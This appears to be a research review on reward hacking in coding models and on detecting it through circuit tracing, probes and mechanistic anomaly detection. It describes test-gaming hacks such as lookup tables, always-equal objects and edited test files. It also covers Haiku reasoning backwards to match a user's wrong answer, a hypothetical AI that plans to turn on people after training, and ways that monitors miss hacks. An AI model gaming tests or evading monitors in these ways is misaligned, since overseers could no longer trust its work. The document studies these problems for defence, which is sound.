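Another user asked Haiku for 5 times the cosine of 23423 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine, so that its working would end at the user's answer. It also gave 0.8 as the square root of 0.64, but for a different reason.

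Changing the hint confirmed this. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning followed whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, it still found that the square root of 64 was 8, despite some second-guessing. Changing an expected output in the tests for `median` would be a similar check. In the cosine problem, inhibiting the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" also moved the model away from 0.8, so the backwards path did influence the answer.

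The backwards path uses ordinary division, which Haiku also needs for honest arithmetic. Both paths presumably share even more basic features. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of the features active in addition problems only indicate that the text is about mathematics or make a number more likely to come next. The paths differ in whether the model computes its answer from the question or from the answer the user wants.

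It's less clear why Haiku takes one path rather than the other. The graphs hold fixed the model's attention, which determines what parts of the text it draws information from. They therefore can't explain why Haiku uses the hint, where a signal for choosing between the paths would matter most. Also, Haiku can compute the square root but not the cosine, so the comparison doesn't show a model choosing a shortcut over an honest method it could have used.

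Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) provide some evidence about when a model decides to follow a hint. They gave several families of language models multiple-choice questions with hints, and trained probes to predict when a model would change its answer and write a justification that didn't mention the hint. The probes worked on activations from before the model had written any reasoning, so they couldn't be picking up the text of the justification. They might still have detected how hard the question was for the model rather than a decision to follow the hint, since a model is more likely to follow a hint when the question is hard.

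### How much the tracing captures

Attribution graphs leave out much of a model's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a smaller, 18-layer model. When they fully replaced its MLPs with their interpretable features, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a selected set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so this result doesn't mean that the features capture half of what the model does.

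The graph for a single prompt is more accurate because it includes the replacement's errors as extra components, but nobody can say what those components mean. Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the components and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. Even then, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

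If a traced shortcut and a traced honest solution appear to have nothing in common, they might still share parts in attention, in the errors or among the pruned components. Positive findings are more reliable, particularly when changing a feature in the original model has the predicted effect.

Human judgement also affects how researchers group features and name their roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *ADAG* and found groups of features responsible for a harmful-advice jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A similar tool could make it practical to compare hundreds of hacks with honest solutions instead of a few chosen examples.

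### Pleasing a biased grader

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a person. Those researchers first trained the model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to act on some of these biases. It began to act on others too, including a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

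Features related to the biases contributed to these extra verses. Inhibiting them cut the probability of one such verse from about 48% to 12%. The features also contributed when the model answered a question about law schools and then added advice to call emergency services or vote. The same features therefore supported several ways of seeking a high score from the grader, including some that training had never directly rewarded.

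The chocolate bias worked partly differently. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, contributed most. Training had apparently built a direct habit of suggesting chocolate whenever the topic was food. But steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the habit wasn't strong enough to produce the original answer by itself.

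This is the closest traced example of reward hacking, and it had both a general strategy for scoring well with the grader and a habit tied to one topic. A coding model could have either. It might represent what the tests accept and look for a way to satisfy them, or it might begin programs with an object that compares as equal to everything because training rewarded that. The general strategy could be less common in models that nobody has taught about their grader's flaws.

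One of the bias features was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues checked, though most of them presumably gave the model no chance to act on a bias. The feature's activity alone therefore can't show that the model has chosen to act on one. The model also needed a cue, such as a request for a poem.

### Reusing and redirecting circuits

Traced circuits often share parts across tasks. In Haiku, features for adding numbers also appear in very different contexts that require addition. Some concept features work in several languages, and Haiku has a higher proportion of these than a smaller model. This sharing makes it less likely that a coding model has a complete, separate set of skills for writing hacks.

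A shortcut and a full computation can contribute to the same answer. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another went straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt they examined. A shortcut could therefore contribute to a program that looks entirely honest, and a real attempt at the problem could contribute to a hack.

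Post-training can also connect existing features in new ways. Haiku has features for harmful requests in general, which draw on features for particular kinds of harm. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning formed the general features by combining the specific ones. In the model with the biased grader, training seems to have linked the concept of reward-model biases to the assistant's role in a conversation. Both findings fit the view that training on flawed tests mostly redirects skills a model already has, but they come from tracing finished models rather than comparing circuits before and after training.

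In a simpler example, an image classifier may learn to recognise water birds from the water behind them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that retraining only the last layer, on images where the background was no longer a reliable clue, could make the network rely on the bird itself. Evidently, the earlier layers had learned to recognise both the bird and the background, but the last layer had given the background too much weight.

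If hacking works like this, a model that hacks constantly could still have the ability to solve problems honestly, and a small change could get it to use that ability again. But the last layer of a classifier only weighs features to choose a label, whereas a coding model has to write a whole program in which each token affects what comes next.

### A few decisive tokens

If training mostly redirects existing skills, a trained model might differ from the original at only a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured this for mathematics by comparing the next-token probabilities of trained and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B at each position in answers the trained versions wrote. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions with one training method and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains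 a model to imitate given answers, changed the probabilities at many more positions.

The team then had the original model answer problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and replaced its choices with the trained model's where the two differed most.

| Training method | Who writes most of the answer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| More conservative | Original model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% |
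| More conservative | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 26% → about 8% |
| Less conservative | Original model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% |
| Less conservative | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → about 8% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that replacing a few tokens can recover the trained model's accuracy, and that the most efficient way to choose them is by how much training raised or lowered each token's log probability. In *Sparse but Critical*, where the models differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was already among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time.

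The decisive tokens for hacking might be the first few of the program, such as `table = {`. The original model might complete the lookup table when given only those tokens. That would suggest that training had changed which program the model chooses much more than its ability to write it.

The mathematics results aren't evidence of a single switch, however. Accuracy rose smoothly as the researchers swapped in more tokens, and many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a person. A change that shows up at only a few tokens may still come from small changes throughout the weights. These measurements show where training's effects appear in the text, but not which of the model's components produce them.

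No one seems to have made the same measurement for reward hacking. One could let the original model write programs, swap in tokens from a version trained on flawed tests, and count how many swaps it takes to reproduce the hacks. A print statement that reports success might need only one or two swaps. If a `conftest.py` hack needed swaps throughout, training probably taught the model something about how to write it.

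### The six median solutions

Nobody has traced a model writing any of the six solutions to `median`, so the last column of this table is conjecture.

| Solution | Closest traced case | How a model might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| General solution | Haiku computing a square root | Ordinary coding circuits work out the method |
| Odd-only solution | None | The same circuits, without the even case |
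| Patched solution | Direct and two-step paths to "Austin" | Ordinary circuits write the sort, and copying supplies the extra branch |
| Lookup table | Haiku working backwards from a hint | The model copies expected values using shared coding skills |
| Always-equal object | The chocolate habit | Training attaches a fixed trick to coding problems in general |
| Edited test file | Verses written to please a grader | A general strategy for satisfying the grader, or another fixed trick |

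The odd-only solution is the hardest to connect with a separate mechanism. It resembles the incomplete programs that Zhao and colleagues found far more often than deliberate exploits. If the model's computation didn't involve the even case, a traced circuit would contain no shortcut.

A model could produce the lookup table by copying tests it can see or by recalling tests from pretraining. Haiku's use of the hint suggests that copying would rely heavily on ordinary skills. Recall might instead use the partly separate mechanisms that Yan and colleagues traced.

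The always-equal object is probably the best candidate for a separate mechanism, because it doesn't depend on the problem. The model doesn't need to understand medians or have expected values to copy. But it still has to write a valid Python class, and it probably does that with the same circuits it uses in honest programs.

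## When two mechanisms cannot be told apart

Even if a model has a separate mechanism for writing always-equal objects, a person reading one of its programs still has to work out which mechanism produced it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal for doing this without knowing in advance what a hack looks like. It would compare the model's internal reasons for an output with its reasons on reference data, the examples that define normal behaviour. Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in 2022, and Christiano used an example from number theory to describe how it could fail.

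### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there. A prediction that it will appear on camera isn't enough, because a thief could tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

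If nobody tampered with anything in the reference data, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. ARC calls this the normal reason for the observation. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, the reason would not count as normal. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

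In the `median` example, the tests play the part of the cameras, and a lookup table that passes them is like the fake diamond.

This detector looks for unusual processing, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs or outputs. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than any it has received before. If the model adds them the same way as before, the detector should not flag it.

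### How much the normal reason explains

ARC states the problem with a function f, which could be the reward an attempt earns. Its average over the reference data is E[f]. Given a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on the reference data.

*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes this using features of a model's activations. Researchers would first find features that explain why the model earns a high reward on the reference data, where it is assumed to behave well. They would then use the same features to predict its reward on a new input. If the model earns much more than the features predict, it must be earning the reward for some other reason.

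Suppose reference attempts earn 0.6 on average, and one feature, k, measures how fully the model has worked out an algorithm. An explanation based on k predicts a reward of 0.6 + 0.1(k − 5). Two new attempts both earn 1, which is 0.4 above average. The first has k = 9, so the predicted reward is 1 and k accounts for the whole 0.4. The second has k = 5, so the predicted reward is 0.6 and k accounts for none of it. A detector would flag the second attempt. These numbers are invented, and nobody has an explanation this simple for a real coding model.

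Looking for unusual activations would be simpler, but it treats every direction as equally important, and Neyman points out that what makes an attempt anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations. The relevant feature could be the product of three of them, for example. Imagine that the reference data contain these four activations equally often:

$$(1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,-1),\quad (-1,1,-1),\quad (-1,-1,1)$$

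The product of the three values is always 1. A new activation of (−1, −1, −1) has a product of −1, but each value and each pair of values in it is common. It is also exactly as far from the average as the others, so a detector that measures distance from the average would miss it.

A model may also have several normal reasons for its outputs. ARC's proposed method allows for this by checking whether a new output still has an explanation after the detector leaves out reasons that rarely mattered. Suppose 70% of the passing programs in the reference data contain a general algorithm, 29.5% correctly call a library function, and 0.5% special-case the tests. If the detector may ignore up to 1% of passes, it can leave out special-casing but not the library function. A new program that passes by using a lookup table then has no remaining explanation, so the detector flags it. It would also flag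 an equally rare honest method, which is a version of the harmless novelty problem.

### Two assumptions

The method works only if gaming is a distinct mechanism and distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. ARC hoped to prove both, though either could be true without the other.

The experiments on activations, ablations and suppressed hacks mostly test whether gaming is a distinct mechanism. It may well not be one when a model writes the median function that works only for odd-length lists.

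However, hacking can count as a distinct mechanism even if it shares a code-writer with honest problem solving. Filan asked Xu about an AI that checks the date each day and plans to turn on people on day 50, after training ends on day 40. The AI follows the same routine throughout. Xu replied that an explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. That explanation fails on day 50, when the result changes. Similarly, if a choice signal was always set to "honest" in the reference data, flipping it would be a new mechanism even if a single code-writer produced all the programs.

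ARC's requirement that the detector be efficient matters because a slow check often exists. For example, one could test a median function on every list up to some length. The detector would be useful only if it took a reasonable amount of computation compared with running the model.

### Why 561 looks like a prime

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to show how mechanisms could be hard to tell apart. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a, called the base, and divides aⁿ by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a. With base 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The number 15 fails because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8.

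Every prime passes for every base. So does 561, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's little theorem explains why. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The same is true of a⁵⁶⁰ if p − 1 divides 560, which it does for all three factors:

$$560 = 2\times 280 = 10\times 56 = 16\times 35$$

So a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 3, 11 or 17. This is also true when one of those primes divides a, since both remainders are then 0. Because 561 is the product of these three different primes, a⁵⁶¹ and a also leave the same remainder when divided by 561.

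A prime passes because it has no smaller factors other than 1, whereas 561 passes because the effects of its factors happen to cancel out. Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers, and they are rare. There are 168 primes below 1,000 but only one Carmichael number, 561. Someone who assumed that every number that passes the test is prime would almost never be wrong about a random number.

Problems arise when someone searches for a number that passes a primality test and also has some other property. Christiano considers properties that are rare among primes but common among other numbers. Multiples of 11 above 100 are an extreme case, since none of them is prime, and the smallest that passes for every base is 561. Training on flawed tests is also a search, and it is more likely to find hacks when honest solutions are scarce, as they were for Wu and Tang's small models on hard LeetCode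 problems.

The Miller-Rabin test can tell 561 from a prime. It divides 560 by 2 until it reaches an odd number, 35, and then starts from 2³⁵ and squares repeatedly:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remainder when divided by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The test proves that 561 isn't prime because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which makes 67 a square root of 1 when we keep only remainders after dividing by 561. If n is prime, the only such roots are 1 and n − 1, because n has to divide x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. But 561 is 33 × 17, and 33 divides 66 while 17 divides 68, so here the test also reveals some factors. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail to show that 561 isn't prime.

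Whether the Fermat test already produced this evidence depends on how one calculates 2⁵⁶¹. One standard method builds up the exponent from its leading binary digits, passing through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰. The number 67, which is the evidence, appears among the intermediate values, but the test checks only the final remainder. Another standard method calculates 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on up to 2⁵¹², then multiplies together the powers it needs. It gets the same final remainder but never produces 67.

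A system can therefore contain a working test but no way to distinguish the two reasons for passing it. A probe could find the evidence with the first method if its designer knew what to look for, but with the second method the detector would have to do a new calculation.

### The case for and against the conjecture

The Miller-Rabin test efficiently distinguishes primes from Carmichael numbers, so they are not a counterexample to ARC's conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano didn't know of any clear counterexample. It would also be strange for a hidden structure to affect what a computation does without leaving any detectable sign.

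But some calculations do reveal that a structure exists without showing what it is. Suppose that Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, and Bob can do only job 1. Put an unknown in a matrix for each job that a person can do, and a zero for each that they can't:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} x & y \\ z & 0\end{pmatrix} = -yz$$

The determinant isn't identically zero, so each person can be given a different job. In this small case the answer also shows who does what, but for a large matrix one can substitute random numbers and calculate the determinant without finding an assignment.

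Christiano doubted the conjecture for two main reasons. It covers every possible computation, from number theory to neural networks, and such sweeping claims are usually false. The lack of counterexamples is also only weak evidence for it, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample.

The other reason is that finding a way to tell two mechanisms apart may be much harder than finding the mechanisms. People knew the Fermat test long before they discovered stronger tests, such as Miller-Rabin, in the 1970s. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, might similarly find a Fermat test and never find Miller-Rabin. Christiano would be more optimistic if there were an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into Miller-Rabin, perhaps by specifying which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. That specification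 would have to be shorter than the Fermat test, so that it would probably be no harder to learn.

He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That is low for a first-choice plan, but the alternatives looked bad too. If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, rewarding a model for honest answers won't help, because training can't produce a model that can detect it. Interpretability would have the same problem.

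### Backdoors and obfuscation

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved results about a simpler version of the problem. A backdoor makes a function behave differently on a secret trigger. In their game, an attacker chooses a function f that outputs 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs. Chance then picks a trigger x* from that distribution, and the attacker builds a second function f* such that

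$$\Pr\bigl(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\bigr)\le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who saw it before choosing the original function could start with one that already had a backdoor for that trigger and then remove it. The clean and altered functions would then look alike.

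With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can give 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one.

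The defender can win by learning a replacement for the suspicious function from examples of its behaviour, then checking whether the two agree on the input in question. If the backdoor changes the answer on at most 1 in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 2,000 examples has at most about a 20% chance of including one of those inputs. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the method more reliable. The method works when ordinary functions in the class can be learned from that many examples.

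This defence never looks at how the function works. Christiano and colleagues found a much faster one that does, for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. It counts the questions needed to reach the answer. Suppose that a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and that inputs are uniformly random. Each endpoint that takes 20 or more questions to reach receives at most one input in 2²⁰, so fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach any such endpoint. If the backdoor can change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the question counts for the trigger in the original and altered trees must add up to at least 40. The original almost certainly takes fewer than 20 questions, so the altered tree takes more than 20, which reveals the backdoor.

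Simple checks like this don't work for every kind of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random data, every component of the formula receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that looked for unusual activity in one component at a time would find nothing. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where n is the number of input variables.

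The paper shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for circuits in general. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, changes its output for one input, and scrambles the circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell where the change is. If the circuit listed its exception openly, like the extra branch in the patched `median` function, the defender could check whether the input matched it.

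This falls just short of a counterexample to the conjecture, because each scrambled circuit does have a very fast detector, which checks whether the input equals x*. The defender can't find that detector by studying the circuit. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient general method for finding detectors in finished circuits. It leaves open whether a detector always exists, but knowing that one exists would be little help in monitoring a real model without a way to find it.

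Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, although it might still make a model hard to interpret. Developers also have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch training. The defender could easily find the trigger if it had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit.

The results apply to reward hacking only loosely. Hacks appear wherever the tests are weak, rather than in response to a random trigger. A model that frequently hacks also breaks the rule that f* must almost always agree with f. The defence that learns a replacement could easily fail if the replacement learned the same hacks.

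### ARC's position in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved away from trying to prove the conjecture directly. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer says mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan and mostly on hold. He thinks it would solve reward hacking if it worked, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic.

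ARC now focuses on explaining why models perform well at all. One result is a method that estimates a simple neural network's average output from its weights. For typical random weights, it is more efficient than running the network on many sample inputs. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, so the estimator needs extra information about it. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a family of such estimators, each with its own computing budget. Because of the obfuscation problem, ARC wants to record new structure as training creates it instead of recovering it from the finished model.

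*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), states a conjecture that is the closest thing to a precise version of ARC's older hopes. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. It would be a striking coincidence if none did. ARC conjectures that whenever this happens, there is a reason that is short and quick to check, and that a single checking procedure would accept a reason for all of these circuits but for almost no random ones.

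*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. Neither work settles whether mechanisms can be told apart. Even if every surprising regularity has a reason, the reason may be hard to find, and a detector would still have to decide whether it applied to a particular output.

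Christiano (2026) made a similar distinction in *Returning to ARC*, after returning to lead the organization. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. His earlier 20% estimate was about a different claim, so the 10% is not an update of it.

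### Does a coding model know that it is gaming?

Christiano also considered what to do if some mechanisms can't be told apart:

- Make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task is easier.
- Make them hard enough to fool that nobody could do it by accident, and then show that any system deliberately trying to fool them must be able to recognise what it is doing.
- Define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, build a detector for the cases where it knows, and check that there are no others.

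For coding tasks, the obvious way to harden the sensors is to write better tests and stop the model from editing them. This is much easier than protecting every camera in the world, though no test suite for a large program covers everything.

The other two options depend on what the AI knows. In the diamond example, the model that predicts what the cameras show may be like the Fermat test. It correctly predicts a picture of a diamond, but nothing in it represents whether the diamond is real. Christiano found this very strange, and noted that one could say such a model doesn't know about the tampering. But he warned against treating that as an excuse while "knowledge" is so vaguely defined, since the diamond would be gone either way.

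Unlike this predictor, a coding model writes the hack itself. To produce a lookup table, it has to find the expected values and copy them, so its computation probably contains signs of what it is doing. When Jiang and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own finished files, it recognised shortcuts almost perfectly on problems with read-only tests. The model therefore already has an efficient way to tell obvious hacks from honest code.

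That result provides little evidence about subtle hacks, however. Another language model supplied most of the labels, so the experiment mainly measured performance on hacks that a language model could recognise. If a hack fooled the labeller, the experiment would have counted it as honest code.

Training can also reward a hack that the model doesn't recognise as one. Beigi and colleagues' model wrote some hacks early in training, when it still classified most hacks as correct solutions, and only later learned to recognise them. A detector that relied on the model's ability to recognise hacks would probably have missed many early ones but had a much better chance of catching later ones. However, Hu and colleagues found that a model may recognise a hack in someone else's program but not in its own.

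The model in the vault example predicts what the cameras will show, so the reason for its prediction lies somewhere inside its computation. But a coding model doesn't have to predict the test results, because a separate program runs its code and reports them, so part of the reason for a high reward lies outside the model. With the always-equal object, tracing the program as it runs would show why the tests passed, even if nobody could tell from the activations whether the model had intended them to pass that way.

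## Anomaly detection when hacking is part of the reference data

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, so it can catch reward hacking only where hacking is unusual. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on visible tests without a penalty, 85% of its passing programs were hacks. A detector that used those programs as reference data could miss nearly every hack even if it worked as designed.

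### Separable but not anomalous

As an illustration, suppose an internal measure averages 0 for honest attempts and 4 for hacks, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The groups hardly overlap, and a random hack outscores a random honest attempt 99.8% of the time.

A simple anomaly detector flags any attempt that scores more than three standard deviations above the mean of the reference data. If a fraction p of the reference data are hacks, the threshold is

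$$4p + 3\sqrt{1 + 16p(1-p)}$$

The first term is the mean. The square root is the standard deviation, which grows because the hacks lie far from the honest attempts.

| Hacks in the reference data | Threshold | Hacks caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.00 | 84% |
| 1% | 3.27 | 77% |
| 10% | 5.09 | 14% |
| 30% | 7.46 | 0.03% |

The wider spread causes most of the damage. When 10% of the reference data are hacks, the mean rises by only 0.4, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.56, and the detector multiplies the standard deviation by three.

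A classifier trained on labelled examples could put its cut-off at 2, halfway between the groups. It would catch 98% of hacks and wrongly flag 2% of honest attempts however common hacks were, because how separable two groups are depends on how far apart they lie. Whether one group is anomalous also depends on how rare it is.

More robust statistics help when contamination is low. A detector that uses the median and the typical distance from the median, instead of the mean and standard deviation, catches about 66% of hacks at 10% contamination but only about 2% at 30%.

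A detector that flags only high scores also relies on someone knowing that hacks score high. Without that knowledge, it has to flag scores far from the mean in either direction. If half the reference data are hacks, the mean is 2 and the two groups are equally far from it, so distance from the mean has an AUC of 0.5. If 90% are hacks, the detector flags 14% of honest attempts and almost no hacks, because the mean is now close to the hacks' scores.

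Clustering could separate hacks from honest solutions without labels, but it wouldn't show which group is which. Most of Qwen3-8B's passing programs are hacks, so assuming that the smaller group contains the hacks would label both groups wrongly. Clustering might also split the attempts differently, such as by whether they pass the tests.

Even when the reference data contain no hacks, an anomaly detector can miss hacks that a classifier could separate from honest attempts. Suppose that each activation has 4,096 numbers, as Qwen3-8B's do, and that they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Hacks differ from honest attempts in only one of these numbers, by 4 on average. A detector that adds up the squared distances from the reference average gives honest attempts a mean score of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and hacks a mean score only 16 higher. Its AUC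 is about 0.55, whereas a classifier that uses only the number that differs has an AUC of 0.998.

Jiang and colleagues accidentally encountered a related problem when their first set of labels marked thousands of hacks as honest, including many attempts that emptied the test file and wrote no solution. Two kinds of detector trained on those labels ranked these attempts below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20. The probe that averages the eight highest scores still had an AUC of 0.80. These detectors learned from labels rather than from rarity, but the cause was similar because the examples of normal behaviour included hacks.

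### Tampered measurements and quirky models

Experiments on anomaly detection have mostly used reference data that researchers knew to be clean. In an early example, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated stories with questions about them. A rule supplied a "measurement" for each question, which sometimes differed from the true answer. Detection methods received trusted examples with correct measurements, then had to find false measurements in other examples. This is a text version of the diamond in the vault, with measurements in place of the cameras.

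Roger and colleagues recommended building better benchmarks and training a policy, so that researchers could measure success more directly. The later experiments that trained coding models on flawed tests nearly follow the second recommendation, but they mostly used labelled probes or concept directions rather than anomaly detection.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) kept the split between trusted and untrusted examples. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other subjects.

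A detector could do well at this task just by recognising the name Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Adding the extra names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests some of the earlier success had come from recognising names.

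Some detectors measured how far an activation was from the trusted average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Others estimated how ablating each attention head would change the answer, which is closer to comparing the model's reasons. The table shows the average AUC across detectors for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
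| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| City hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but much less reliably on other subjects. Llama's last three scores aren't really failures of detection, because the model never learned to answer differently for Bob on those tasks. It did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, where the best detectors reached only 0.58 and 0.74. *MAD research update 2*, from EleutherAI, the group that ran these experiments, concludes that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it. EleutherAI then gave this work a lower priority.

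The correct answers to the science questions also changed unintentionally between the two datasets. More than 99% were "true" in the trusted data, and more than 99% were "false" in the test data. Almost every test question therefore differed from the trusted data in a harmless way, which may have hidden the difference between Alice and Bob.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new mechanistic methods, which look at the model's reasons for its output, consistently beat detectors that used only activations. In the later experiments on Mistral, both kinds had average AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.85. Detectors did better when they could also use a batch of unlabelled test data. The best of these had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

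More encouragingly, the detector based on distance from the trusted average did about as well on Mistral when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.83) as when they disagreed (0.79). Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect different reasons for the same output. However, a detector that responded to the type of name would show the same pattern.

The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob largely explained how well detection worked. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance by the total variance and found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. In the example with 4,096 numbers, the ratio is about 0.004 if hacks and honest attempts are equally common. A clear difference along one direction can therefore be too small a part of the whole activation for these detectors to detect.

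The trusted data contained no Bob prompts, so all these scores come from the favourable case. A direct test of contamination would be to repeat the experiment with Bob prompts added to 1%, 10% and 30% of the trusted data.

### Does the difference last?

The internal difference between hacks and honest attempts could also fade as hacking becomes habitual. A model that at first has to work out how to exploit the tests might later produce the same exploit automatically. In that case, even a classifier trained on labelled examples would eventually fail.

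Wu and Tang checked whether training changed their directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They recomputed the directions in models trained with and without access to the test function. Each new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, an angle of about 8 degrees or less.

The directions came from pairs of everyday sentences, so this result shows only that the models still represented those sentences in much the same way. The computation behind a hack could have changed. For example, a habitual hack could stop using the shortcut direction even if the direction never moved. But hacks kept scoring high along it, so a fixed threshold from early in training would still flag them, while a threshold that followed the rising average would not.

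Jiang and colleagues have the best evidence that hacks can remain separable after they become normal. In one set of runs, they gave their probe-based penalty a weight of only 0.5, so the model still had an incentive to hack. Hacks that passed the tests earned an average reward of about 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for failed attempts. When the researchers extended five of these runs, about 95% of passing programs on held-out problems were hacks, but the probe still separated hacks from other passing programs in the training data with an AUC of 1.00.

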